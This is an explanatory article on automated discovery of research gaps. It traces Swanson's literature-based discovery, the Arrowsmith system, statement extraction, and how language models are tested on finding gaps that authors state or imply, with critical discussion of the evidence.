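# Automating the discovery of gaps in a research literature

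## What a research gap is and why a place in the literature may be empty

Automated gap discovery uses computer programs to find questions that published research has left open. Its founding case dates from 1986, when the American information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. He had noticed that separate sets of papers linked fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome to the thickness of the blood, but that nobody had combined the findings. A later clinical study supported his proposal.

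Swanson's approach, now called literature-based discovery, finds new hypotheses by combining published findings that nobody has yet combined. Most of its applications have been medical. Newer tools search networks of papers and concepts, or ask a language model what a field has missed. All of these methods start from empty places in the literature. A place can be empty for several reasons, most of which make it a poor place to look.

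### Gaps, questions and ideas

Researchers use the word "gap" loosely, often for work they already planned to do. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, distinguish three notions that people usually conflate. A research gap is a missing piece in a literature, which may be an unanswered question, an untested assumption, or an unresolved conflict. A research question turns a gap into something to investigate, without committing to a method or an answer. An idea is a proposed method or approach for answering one or more such questions.

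Suppose a compound improves a biological marker in mice, but the marker is a poor guide to how human patients fare. The gap is that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients. "Does it help patients, and which ones?" is a research question. A two-year randomised trial in patients over sixty is an idea. The line between gap and question is a little blurred, since an unanswered question counts as a gap, but a gap is a fact about the literature that exists before a person or a program writes a research question about it.

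Separating questions from ideas makes evaluation easier, because a question can be compared with those that real papers went on to pursue, while an idea must be judged on its method, feasibility and likely results. Sinhahajari and colleagues built a test set for this comparison, with 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Language models and human experts reached opposite conclusions about whose questions were more novel.

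*GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) calls a gap explicit when researchers state it in a paper, as in "it remains unknown whether", and implicit when nobody states it but it follows from what the text says. The mouse example, adapted from *GAPMAP*, is implicit because one sentence reports the improvement in mice, another reports the weak correlation in humans, and the reader has to put them together. *GAPMAP* distinguishes three kinds of implicit gap: a chain of claims with a missing link, a finding from a narrow setting that may not hold outside it, and conflicting results that nobody has reconciled. Explicit gaps are easier to collect, but by definition somebody has already noticed them.

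Swanson's kind of gap, two literatures that nobody has connected, is one of several. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorts the openings that researchers respond to into six patterns: disconnected literatures, contradictions, missing explanations, results or assumptions with too narrow a scope, missing evidence or means of measurement, and failures or risks that need attention. A program that searches only for missing links cannot find most of these.

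### How a program represents a literature

A gap-finder works on a collection of texts called a corpus, which may be a few dozen papers or a database like OpenAlex, with more than 250 million academic works. One can draw a citation graph from a corpus. This is a network in which each point is a paper and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. In a concept graph, the points are concepts, and a link joins two of them when a paper mentions both. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues built a concept graph from 34 million papers published between 1900 and 2020 in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), adding a link the first time two concepts appeared in the same paper.

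An embedding represents a text or a concept as a list of numbers. The numbers give it a position in a space where things with similar meaning or use lie close together. In *Filling holes in science draws collective attention*, Luo and Evans (2026) gave every concept in 19 disciplines a list of 100 numbers, learned from which concepts appear on the same papers. Two concepts lie far apart in this space if researchers have rarely used them together, either directly or through other concepts. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to summarise a paper or write a research question on request.

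These tools can be scored on precision, the share of their output that is right, and recall, the share of the right answers that they find. Salem and colleagues tested several LLMs on 286 paragraphs about biodiversity, which contained 657 labelled statements of missing knowledge. With whole paragraphs as input, GPT-4o had a precision of 84% and a recall of 42%, while Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, reached 81% and 86%. Recall can only be measured against a list of the right answers, and no such list exists for questions that nobody has asked.

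### Empty places and conspicuous ones

A field with 1,000 concepts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples. Researchers have never combined most of these and have no reason to. A gap stands out when, given the work already done nearby, one would expect somebody to have filled it.

Kedrick and colleagues turn this into something a computer can find. They look for loops in the concept graph, where a ring of linked concepts surrounds a region with no links across it. In one of their examples, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules in 1994 to solve a small case of the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks for a route through a network that visits every point once. Earlier papers had already connected DNA computing to Hamiltonian paths by a chain running through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits (networks of simple logical operations). Adleman's paper linked the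 two ends directly, closing the chain into a ring. Somebody looking at that ring might well have wondered whether DNA could simulate a Boolean circuit. Mitsunori Ogihara and Animesh Ray showed how in 1997, adding a link across the ring.

The fact that existing work surrounds a gap is weaker evidence that the gap is worth filling than the example suggests. Luo and Evans compared three kinds of hole: a gap between two concepts, which a paper fills by using both; a loop, which takes a paper that spans three; and a hollow shell, which takes four. Papers had filled 73.5% of the gaps, 8.1% of the loops and 0.2% of the shells. Low rates are unsurprising, because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with each added concept and few researchers know three or four distant subjects well. Whether these rates amount to a loss depends on how combinations become useful. If useful pairs lead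 to useful triples, ordinary research will find the triples in time. But some combinations, such as certain drug mixtures, are useful only when every part is present, so researchers have no partial successes to guide them. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases from the geometry.

### Asked and unasked questions

An open problem on a list is also a gap, but it differs from a question nobody has asked. Somebody has already formulated the problem and thought it worth writing down, and perhaps a few people have tried it and failed. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, some with cash prizes that indicated how hard or important he thought they were. An unasked question is harder to find because there is no existing wording to search for, and nobody has yet said it is worth answering.

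A problem can be on a list of open problems and still be neglected. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which selects the hardest-looking and most interesting of the remaining Erdős problems to test AI, notes that many of those AI had already solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until a website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture was one of the exceptions. A problem may also be listed as open only because whoever keeps the list doesn't know of an answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that screened 700 conjectures labelled open and dealt with 13, some by finding new solutions and others by finding old ones in the literature.

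Not every field keeps a list of unsolved problems. Kedrick and colleagues point out that physical scientists tend to share a set of them, while social scientists agree much less about which questions most need an answer. A list can also include only questions that somebody has thought of. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tries to find questions that nobody has asked by searching for directions that make sense but have low "availability", meaning that existing researchers would not readily think of them, given what they have worked on.

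### Why a place may be empty

A gap-finder is meant to find only the places that are empty because researchers have neglected them, but places that are empty for the other reasons below can look the same in a graph or an embedding.

Neglect means that a question is sound and answerable but researchers have passed it over. Human genetics has a well-documented case. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together the studies found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, most of them already well known. The larger number is weak evidence on its own, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and nearly all of them will change in some experiment. Alzheimer's disease gives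 stronger evidence of neglect, since 44% of the genes that a US National Institutes of Health programme had picked out as promising targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Fear of obscurity is a poor reason to avoid less-studied genes, because papers on them have tended to collect more citations since 2001.

Other places are empty because somebody did the study, found nothing and didn't publish it. Scientists call this the file drawer problem. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fewer than 2 in 100 articles on animal models of stroke report a null finding, which seems too low to reflect the results laboratories actually got. Later researchers may spend time and money repeating an unpublished experiment, and a gap-finder would direct them to it. The problem is much more common in some fields than in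 others, and some critics think the alarm about it is exaggerated.

Some questions already have an answer under another name. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a method by Mary Tai for finding the area under a blood-sugar curve, which turned out to be the trapezoidal rule of elementary calculus. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of researchers' reports, describes a subtler case. Erdős had asked whether, for any entire function *f* that is not a polynomial (an entire function is one that is smooth over the whole complex plane), there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper had proved a theorem about integrals of e^(−*F*) for subharmonic functions *F*, a broad class. The function *F* = λ log|*f*| is subharmonic, and e^(−*F*) is then |*f*|^(−λ), so the older theorem answers the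 question. The 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The answer to another Erdős problem was in a side remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

Some questions go unanswered because researchers abandon the assumption behind them. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium they supposed light to travel in, but they stopped asking after special relativity removed the need for an ether. Other questions are too trivial to need a paper, such as the boiling point of water in each town in Belgium, which is determined by air pressure.

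A question may also be sound and interesting but impossible to answer. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the example of very low doses of radiation. In mice, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting a rise that small directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60% confidence. Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. A later chapter, *Science and Its Limits*, adds that even an experiment this large would leave the extrapolation to humans in doubt.

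Researchers avoid some experiments that they could easily do, for ethical or safety reasons. No ethics committee would let a researcher assign pregnant women at random to drink heavily, so the literature on alcohol in pregnancy has animal experiments and observational studies but no such trial. In 2012 influenza researchers paused their work on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals because they feared accidents and misuse. A program that uses only the papers would find a conspicuous gap in such areas.

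Finally, a gap may appear because the map of the literature is wrong. The gene PCYT1A is also called CT, and a program that confuses it with the CT scan will draw links that don't exist, which may form a loop that looks like a gap. A program can just as easily miss a real connection. Luo and Evans count a hole as filled only when the database's labels for a single paper include all the concepts concerned, so if a paper joins three subjects but has labels for only two, the hole still appears open.

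These reasons overlap, which makes them harder to tell apart. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that the understudied genes also tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to investigate with standard methods. Some of the apparent neglect in the gene studies is probably due to this difficulty.

### The steps of the task

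Finding gaps by machine therefore takes several stages. The first is to assemble a corpus, and any work it leaves out will look like something nobody has done. A program then generates candidate gaps from a graph, an embedding or a language model. The next stage is to search for earlier answers in other vocabulary and, as far as possible, for attempts that were never published. A person or another program then judges which of the surviving candidates are worth a researcher's time. The last stage is to test the method itself, for instance by giving it only the papers published up to some date and comparing its proposals with what researchers did afterwards.

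## Swanson's method: joining two literatures that do not cite each other

The oldest method for generating candidate gaps is to look for two groups of researchers whose findings bear on each other but who do not read each other's papers. Don Swanson argued in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), and again with Smalheiser in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge: a Ten-Year Update* (1996), that such pairs exist because researchers specialize to cope with the growth of their subject. As the literature grows, the number of specialties goes up while the size of each stays much the same, and the number of possible connections between specialties grows faster than the number of specialties.

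Knowledge can be public and still undiscovered. Swanson drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that published knowledge exists independently of what anyone knows, so it can have consequences that nobody has drawn. If one group has published evidence that A affects B, and another that B affects C, anyone who read both could conclude that A might affect C. Somebody may have thought of this privately, and there is no way to find out. Swanson and Smalheiser therefore claim only that nobody has published the connection, which a database search can at least check.

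In *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, Davies (1989) describes other forms of undiscovered public knowledge, such as a refutation that has gone unnoticed or weak pieces of evidence that add up to something stronger.

Swanson looked for pairs of literatures that were complementary, meaning that combining them would reveal something that neither contains alone. The pairs also had to be noninteractive, meaning that papers in one do not cite papers in the other and later papers do not cite the two together. Researchers now call the chain from A through B to C the ABC model.

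Isolated pairs of literatures are easy to find, and isolation alone means little. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, Swanson (2011) paired 18 substances with 47 diseases, nearly all picked at random, and searched for papers from 1965 to 1987 on each pair. He found none for 789 of the 846 pairs. Nearly all of the work in the method therefore goes into showing that the two literatures are complementary.

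### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

An attack of Raynaud's syndrome occurs when small blood vessels close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, retraces how Swanson got from the disease to fish oil. While searching for papers on Raynaud's, he found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Platelet aggregation (the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot) and vascular reactivity (the readiness of blood vessels to constrict) also linked fish oil to the disease. In each case fish oil seemed to have an effect that would help patients, so Swanson inferred that it might relieve the disease.

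*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. The two sets contained virtually no references to each other. Other papers did not cite them together, and they did not draw on the same earlier work. The subject terms assigned by indexers did not link them either, so a medical librarian using the standard tools of the time would have had no reason to go from one set to the other.

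Henry Small and Eugene Garfield, two specialists in citation analysis, thought Swanson had given up on citations too soon. In a letter to the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science*, Small and Garfield (1989) suggested that papers on blood might join the two sets through a longer path, in which A causes B1, B1 causes B2 and B2 causes C. They had seen two bodies of work, on AIDS and on the human T-cell leukaemia virus, that were several citation links apart in one year and merged in a later one, after researchers found the causal connection. They accepted that longer paths would produce many more hypotheses, and thought this might be a good thing. With 20 links at every step, there are 400 paths of two steps and 8,000 of three.

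A clinical trial soon followed. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which. The fish oil supplied 3.96 grams a day of eicosapentaenoic acid and 2.64 grams of docosahexaenoic acid, both omega-3 fatty acids. The researchers measured blood flow and pressure in the fingers in room air and in water baths from 40°C down to 10°C, and timed how long the flow in one finger took to stop. They repeated the tests after six, twelve and seventeen weeks. All the patients took olive oil for the last five weeks.

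After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The comparison with olive oil matters more, because this rise is measured only against the group's own starting point. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without any other disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. They report a p-value of 0.05 (the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing), but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about 0.16 on those numbers alone. Finger blood pressure at 10°C, which was 32 mm of mercury higher with fish oil (p = 0.02), is better evidence. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma, did not benefit.

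Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, presented an early report of the trial as support for his argument. The report reasonably supports the idea that reading two literatures together can produce a hypothesis worth testing, but it is weak evidence about fish oil. The inference that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients also did not indicate that it would help only one kind of patient.

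### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, based on eleven links between the two. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine attacks. Epilepsy provided a looser link, because some researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy and others had associated epilepsy with migraine. The other links included serotonin, inflammation, platelet aggregation, stress and the control of blood vessels.

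Eleven weak links can make a better case than one strong one, but only if they are reasonably independent, and several of these are not. For instance, platelets store serotonin and release it when they clump together, so the links through serotonin and platelet clumping overlap.

By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than twelve research groups that had reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or an improvement in patients who took magnesium. This is much better support than a single trial of 32 patients, but it counts only favourable reports, which makes it weaker evidence in a field where null results tend to go unpublished.

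The two literatures were not completely separate. In 1973 a German physician named Vosgerau reported that injections of magnesium glutamate quickly stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Other researchers cited the article only twice in the next fifteen years. Swanson discussed it and a few other neglected reports in his 1988 paper. When he later looked up three of these reports, he found about 57 articles from the following decade that cited at least one of them. All but two also cited his paper, so it probably revived interest in the reports. He guessed that too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could influence migraine, and that the eleven links supplied the missing mechanisms. If he was right, a gap-finder that discards every pair of topics already connected by even one paper will lose some of its best candidates.

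Swanson and Smalheiser describe five further cases. Swanson connected arginine, an amino acid, to blood levels of the growth-related hormone somatomedin C, and medical researchers later proposed a clinical trial. Two cases concern Alzheimer's disease, and in these the two literatures were not isolated from each other. Researchers had already reported that people who took oestrogen developed the disease less often, and Swanson and Smalheiser added a possible explanation involving antioxidants. The other two cases connected dietary magnesium to neurological disease, and enzymes called phospholipases to sleep.

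### Open and closed discovery

Swanson's first search involved a lot of reading and many false leads. He and Smalheiser later developed a program, Arrowsmith, to do part of this work using MEDLINE, a database that then held about 8 million records of medical papers.

The program supports two kinds of search. Open discovery generates hypotheses by starting from one end of the chain and searching for the other. Most authors call the starting point A and the unknown end C, but Swanson and Smalheiser reverse the letters, starting from a disease they call C. Closed discovery helps a researcher who already suspects that A and C are connected decide whether the hypothesis has a plausible mechanism, by searching for Bs that might explain the connection.

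The closed search is the simpler one. Arrowsmith takes the titles of all the papers on A and all the papers on C, and lists every word that appears in both sets. It removes words on a "stoplist" of about 5,000 that are too common or general to be informative. For each remaining word, it displays the titles from the two sets together. If "platelet" remains, the user can see what one group of researchers has found about magnesium and platelets and what another has found about migraine and platelets. The user then has to read the papers and decide whether the findings fit together.

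*Literature-Based Discovery by Lexical Statistics* (Lindsay and Gordon, 1999) describes the open search, using migraine as the starting point. Arrowsmith collects the words that appear in titles with "migraine", then drops general words like "drug" and words that appear there no more often than chance would predict. The remaining words are the Bs. The program then searches for titles that contain one of the Bs and also a dietary factor, a deficiency, a drug or a poison. Restricting the search to these categories removes many useless candidates, but it also means that the program can only find hypotheses of the kind its designers had in mind. Finally, the program ranks the remaining candidates, mainly by how many of the Bs lead to each one.

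### How the candidates multiply

Arrowsmith needs all this filtering because the number of possible chains is enormous. Swanson counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in the 2002 edition of MEDLINE's subject headings. These form over 300 million pairs, even before considering what might connect them. Starting from a single disease still produces many links. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a search from Raynaud's syndrome that found 1,852 linking concepts, even though it used only papers from before 1986.

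A long list is manageable if the good candidates are near the top, but the early cases rank far down. Wren's *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) ranks candidates by how many connections they share with the starting term. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. With a measure based on mutual information, which compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would by chance, fish oil fell to 1,512th and magnesium to 458th.

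Better filters help. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* trained a classifier to recognise promising links, which kept 323 of the 1,852 linking concepts. Restricting these to certain types of concept left 47. Under one of the two ranking rules, fish oil rose from 128th to 45th. The share of linking concepts that were useful rose from 3.7% to 12.8%, but the number of useful ones fell from 68 to 6. A scientist using the filtered list would have less to read, but also far fewer reasons to believe any connection they found.

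Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay at the University of Michigan tried to reproduce Swanson's discoveries with as little medical knowledge as possible. In *Toward discovery support systems* (1996), they reproduced the fish oil discovery. Their program counted words and phrases in complete MEDLINE records, whereas Arrowsmith used titles. "Blood" was the second most prominent term in the papers on Raynaud's, the combination of Raynaud's and blood led to "blood viscosity", and the papers on blood viscosity led to fish oil. At each step a person chose which term to follow. Lindsay and Gordon acknowledge that the counts would have justified following "scleroderma" just as well.

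Their attempt on migraine was harder. They downloaded 1,081 records from 1986 to 1988 and scored every phrase in four ways. Two of the scores counted how many times the phrase appeared and how many records contained it. A third, relative frequency, compared how common the phrase was in the migraine papers with how common it was in MEDLINE as a whole. The fourth, tf × idf, is a standard tool of search engines that multiplies the number of times a term appears by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of records in the database and *n* is the number that contain the term. In a database of 8 million records, using base-10 logarithms, each appearance of a term counts for five if only 80 records contain it and for one if 800,000 do.

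These scores worked well for the first half of the chain. Lindsay and Gordon were looking for twelve intermediate topics (Swanson's eleven and a closely related one), and the simple counts put ten of them among the first few dozen terms. To find the other end of the chain, they started from all twelve topics and listed the top 500 terms for each topic under each of the four scores. Together the lists contained 3,159 different terms, half of which came up for only one topic. They kept the terms that came up for at least eight topics, then removed those that already appeared with "migraine" in more than seven records, and magnesium was not among the terms that remained.

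They tried again using relative frequency alone, and a term now had to come up for only five of the topics.

| | All four scores | Relative frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| Different terms across the twelve topics | 3,159 | 2,956 |
| Topics for which a term had to come up | 8 | 5 |
| Terms that did so | 260 | 230 |
| Magnesium among the final candidates | No | Yes |

Lindsay and Gordon had expected relative frequency to work because it had worked for fish oil. For any single topic, it was generally the worst of the four scores at picking out magnesium, and it succeeded only when they pooled the twelve lists. They suggest that magnesium, unlike fish oil, is too common in medical papers to stand out in those on any one topic. Exactly seven records mentioned both magnesium and migraine, so setting the limit at six records instead of seven would have excluded the answer. Lindsay and Gordon acknowledge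 that they knew what they were looking for. Someone studying a new disease would not know which score to trust, how many topics to require or where to set the limit.

### From shared words to statements

A medical student who reviewed Lindsay and Gordon's candidates kept potassium chloride on the list, with a warning. Researchers use it to trigger spreading depression in the laboratory, so it appears in papers on the subject. A program that counts shared words scores its connection as highly as magnesium's. The counts don't show that potassium chloride starts spreading depression while magnesium inhibits it, or that potassium chloride is only an experimental tool.

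Later systems try to recover what the authors said about the two things by turning sentences into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, called semantic predications. *Argument-predicate distance as a filter for enhancing precision in extracting predications* describes a program that first identifies the genes and diseases in a sentence, then looks for a word that signals a relation between them. "Block" and "inhibit" signal the relation INHIBIT, "stimulate" and "upregulate" signal STIMULATE, and even a preposition can signal a vague association.

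With statements, a program can search for chains that make sense. If a process contributes to a disease, a substance that inhibits the process is a candidate treatment, and one that stimulates it is a candidate cause. A program that only counted words could not distinguish the two. Statements also let a user see why the program proposed something without opening every paper.

Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, applied this to fish oil. They broke Swanson's argument down into 19 associations, of which three make up the hypothesis as people usually describe it and 16 supply the detail. Their method recovered 14 of the 19. This is harder than getting "fish oil" to appear somewhere on a list, because it reconstructs much of the reasoning. But the procedure was only partly automatic, and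 the team had to use structured background knowledge to fill in steps that the papers left out because readers of medical journals already know them.

Turning a sentence into a statement loses information too. One example in the paper on extraction is the claim that a protein called JNK "might promote" diabetes. The resulting statement links JNK to diabetes by the relation PREDISPOSE, with no place for "might". If a chain has two such steps, a program could present a guess based on two others as though it followed from established facts.

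### How much the cases prove

Luck played some part in the fish oil discovery. Swanson described the search as trial and error, and nobody knows how many similar searches would have led nowhere. But the find was not a pure accident, since the search was designed to find a cure for Raynaud's, according to an essay by Eugene Garfield on Clarivate's website. The later cases are better evidence that the method involves more than luck, because one person is unlikely to find seven plausible connections by chance. They show only that Swanson and Smalheiser could find such connections. Both say that recognising a meaningful connection takes a high level of expertise, and they designed their software to help an expert and did not claim it could replace one.

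A more serious problem is that developers have repeatedly used the same few cases. Gordon and Lindsay used fish oil and then magnesium, and Cameron and colleagues used fish oil. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* reports a system that its developers validated on fish oil, magnesium and indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug that Swanson and Smalheiser had linked to Alzheimer's disease. For fish oil, these developers restricted the program to papers from before 1986 so that it could not read the answer, but developers can still adjust a program under this restriction until it produces the known answer. Lindsay and Gordon's change of method shows how easily this can happen even to careful people.

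Rediscovering a known case is also an odd test, because it checks only one item on the list. Wren objects that using it presumes Swanson's way of finding connections was correct. The 1,024 candidates that ranked above fish oil may have been worthless, or a few may have been better ideas, but nobody ran trials of them.

Even if A affects B and B is associated with C, A may not affect C. Thick blood might cause Raynaud's, result from it, or share a cause with it, and thinning the blood would do much good only in the first case. Two causal links may also fail to combine, for instance if A affects B only at a dose nobody could take. Indirect links can also conflict with other evidence. Clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that indomethacin might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but one of the indirect links that Swanson and Smalheiser found suggested that it could worsen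 patients' cognitive problems. The ABC model gives no way to combine these conflicting findings.

Swanson and Smalheiser reply that they never meant the chain as proof, only as a way to call attention to an unnoticed association that may be worth investigating. That is a reasonable answer for an expert with three or four suggestions to check. It is less satisfying when a program produces three thousand, because checking them is then most of the scientific work.

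Perhaps for that reason, scientists followed up few of the suggestions. Much of the early interest came from Swanson's own profession. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, traced who had cited his work and found significant attention from library and information science. The Scientist's *Program uncovers hidden connections in the literature* describes biomedical researchers as slow to adopt the method. The main exception is magnesium, for which Swanson had published a detailed argument in a journal that medical researchers read. He supported it with eleven mechanisms and a handful of forgotten clinical reports, which offer a busy physician much more than a ranked list of terms does.

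### The method in 2025 and 2026

Pu, Beck and Verspoor (2025) find that modern systems for literature-based discovery typically still rely on concept graphs, which record knowledge as links between pairs of concepts, based on either shared mentions or extracted statements. They examined the graph behind one recent system and concluded that representing knowledge in pairs weakens the inferences a program can draw from it.

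For example, DiGiacomo and colleagues found in the fish-oil trial that a certain daily dose, taken over several weeks, delayed attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's but not in those with secondary Raynaud's. A link between "fish oil" and "Raynaud's" leaves out almost all of this. If a program then joins it to another link that also lacks its conditions, the two findings may concern different patients and different doses, and the chain may describe something that could not happen in anyone. The loops and shells that Luo and Evans mapped go beyond pairs, but they also leave out the conditions.

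In 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser thought the main obstacle to automating their method was getting a computer to deal with meaning in ordinary language. Language models have removed much of that obstacle. A model can read the passage that reports a finding, keep its conditions and hedges, and explain why two findings could fit together. But its training data may include many discussions of fish oil and Raynaud's, Swanson's most famous case, which makes that case nearly useless for testing the model.

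## Extracting the gaps that authors state or imply

Swanson had to work out for himself what two literatures had left open. This is often unnecessary, because researchers routinely write down what they don't know. The simplest way to generate candidate gaps is to collect those sentences with a program that can recognise them. It is harder to infer gaps that researchers imply but do not state.

### Cue words

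Early programs searched for cue words and phrases such as "unknown" and "further research is needed". They grew out of work on hedging, the use of words like "may" and "possibly" to qualify a claim. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) describes a semi-automatic way to expand a list of cues, using word embeddings to find words similar in meaning to those already on it.

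Hedging and ignorance overlap only partly. *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge* (Boguslav, Salem and colleagues, 2021) collects "statements of ignorance", which say that scientific knowledge is missing or incomplete. One example, "The exact molecular function of SEPW1 protein is unknown to date", contains no hedge. A sentence reporting that a protein's effects "can be quite different" in different cells is hedged but doesn't say that any knowledge is missing. Cue words, which often signal ignorance, also appear in sentences that don't express it. A statistician who estimates the "unknown parameters" of a model is describing a method, and a sentence about yin and yang may call them "contradictory". Boguslav and colleagues found a misleading example for almost every cue on their list.

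*A Search Engine for Discovery of Scientific Challenges and Directions* (Lahav, Saad Falcon and colleagues, 2021) measured how much these innocent uses matter. Four experts labelled 2,894 sentences from 1,786 papers on COVID-19 and related diseases, marking any that mentioned a challenge (a problem, limitation or gap in knowledge) or a direction for research. A program that picked out challenges by keyword had a precision of 54% and a recall of 76%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.63; F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical papers and then on some of the labelled sentences, reached an F1 of 0.77.

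Some of the remaining errors came from reading sentences in isolation. In one example, a patient had an extremely high level of procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, but no sign of an infection. The model classified this as a problem only when it was also given the neighbouring sentences. In other cases the neighbouring sentences caused errors, and averaging predictions made with and without them raised the F1 score only to 0.78.

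### Kinds of ignorance

Boguslav and colleagues also sorted the cues by what researchers would have to do to remove the ignorance. They read 736 abstracts and 60 full articles on prenatal nutrition and ended up with 1,890 cues in 13 categories. A "full unknown" needs exploration, a "controversy" needs evidence that settles a disagreement, and a "difficult task" needs a better method. A "superficial relationship" is an association that nobody has explained. One category, "question answered by this work", covers a paper's own aims, so a program that collects these sentences will list gaps that the same paper may fill.

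The definition is very broad. Of the 7,304 sentences in the 60 articles, the annotators marked 3,852 as statements of ignorance. Over half of the cues in them belonged to two categories, superficial relationships and "incomplete evidence", which include ordinary words such as "affect" and "support". Only 84 of the 10,289 cues marked an explicit question. A simple neural network that saw only word counts identified the statements with an F1 score of 0.85. That score is high partly because the statements are so common. A program that labelled every sentence a statement of ignorance would score about 0.7.

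Bibal, Salem and colleagues (2024), in *RecSOI*, worked with 2,818 papers containing 715,545 sentences, and estimated that about half of all sentences in papers express some form of ignorance. A list this long is of little use to anyone looking for a project, so they recommend using only five categories: full unknowns, explicit questions, problems, future work and future predictions. These categories account for 13% of the cues in the 60 annotated articles. Their system then ranks statements by how close they are, in an embedding, to the abstracts of the user's own papers. This could help a new doctoral student, but it favours questions close to the student's existing work.

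### Language models and stated gaps

The GAPMAP study by Salem and colleagues tested seven LLMs on four sets of texts. Two sets contain gaps that authors stated. One consists of the biodiversity paragraphs described earlier, which come from international assessments, and the other consists of Lahav and colleagues' COVID-19 sentences, put back in their original sections. The remaining two sets, 212 biomedical paragraphs and about two dozen full articles from 19 fields, test whether the models can infer gaps that authors only imply.

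For the biodiversity paragraphs, Salem and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare each statement a model extracted to the labelled ones. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing other words in between. They counted a score above 0.55 as a match. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had an F1 score of 0.83.

| Model | Biodiversity (F1) | COVID-19 (share of gaps found) | Hidden conclusions recovered, of 212 |
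|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 63.5% | 179 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.83 | 41.7% | 163 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 30.9% | 171 |
| Llama-4-17B | 0.78 | 37.2% | 135 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 | 17.2% | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 14.4% | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 27.9% | 171 |

The COVID-19 papers were harder because they often conveyed a gap through an odd number or a surprising contrast, without a phrase like "remains unknown". GPT-5 found the most gaps, 63.5% of the 973 labelled, when it received the text in pieces of up to 1,000 words. Pooling the output of all seven models raised this to 80.4%, so the models missed different gaps.

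These percentages are closer to recall than to overall accuracy. The labels cover only one gap per section, so Salem and colleagues reasonably did not penalise a model for finding others. They checked that each extra statement contained a cue from a dictionary compiled by Boguslav's group, but this check is weak if the dictionary resembles the 2021 list, which includes common words such as "will", "thus" and "what". A model that extracts more sentences therefore has an advantage, and GPT-5 extracted the most.

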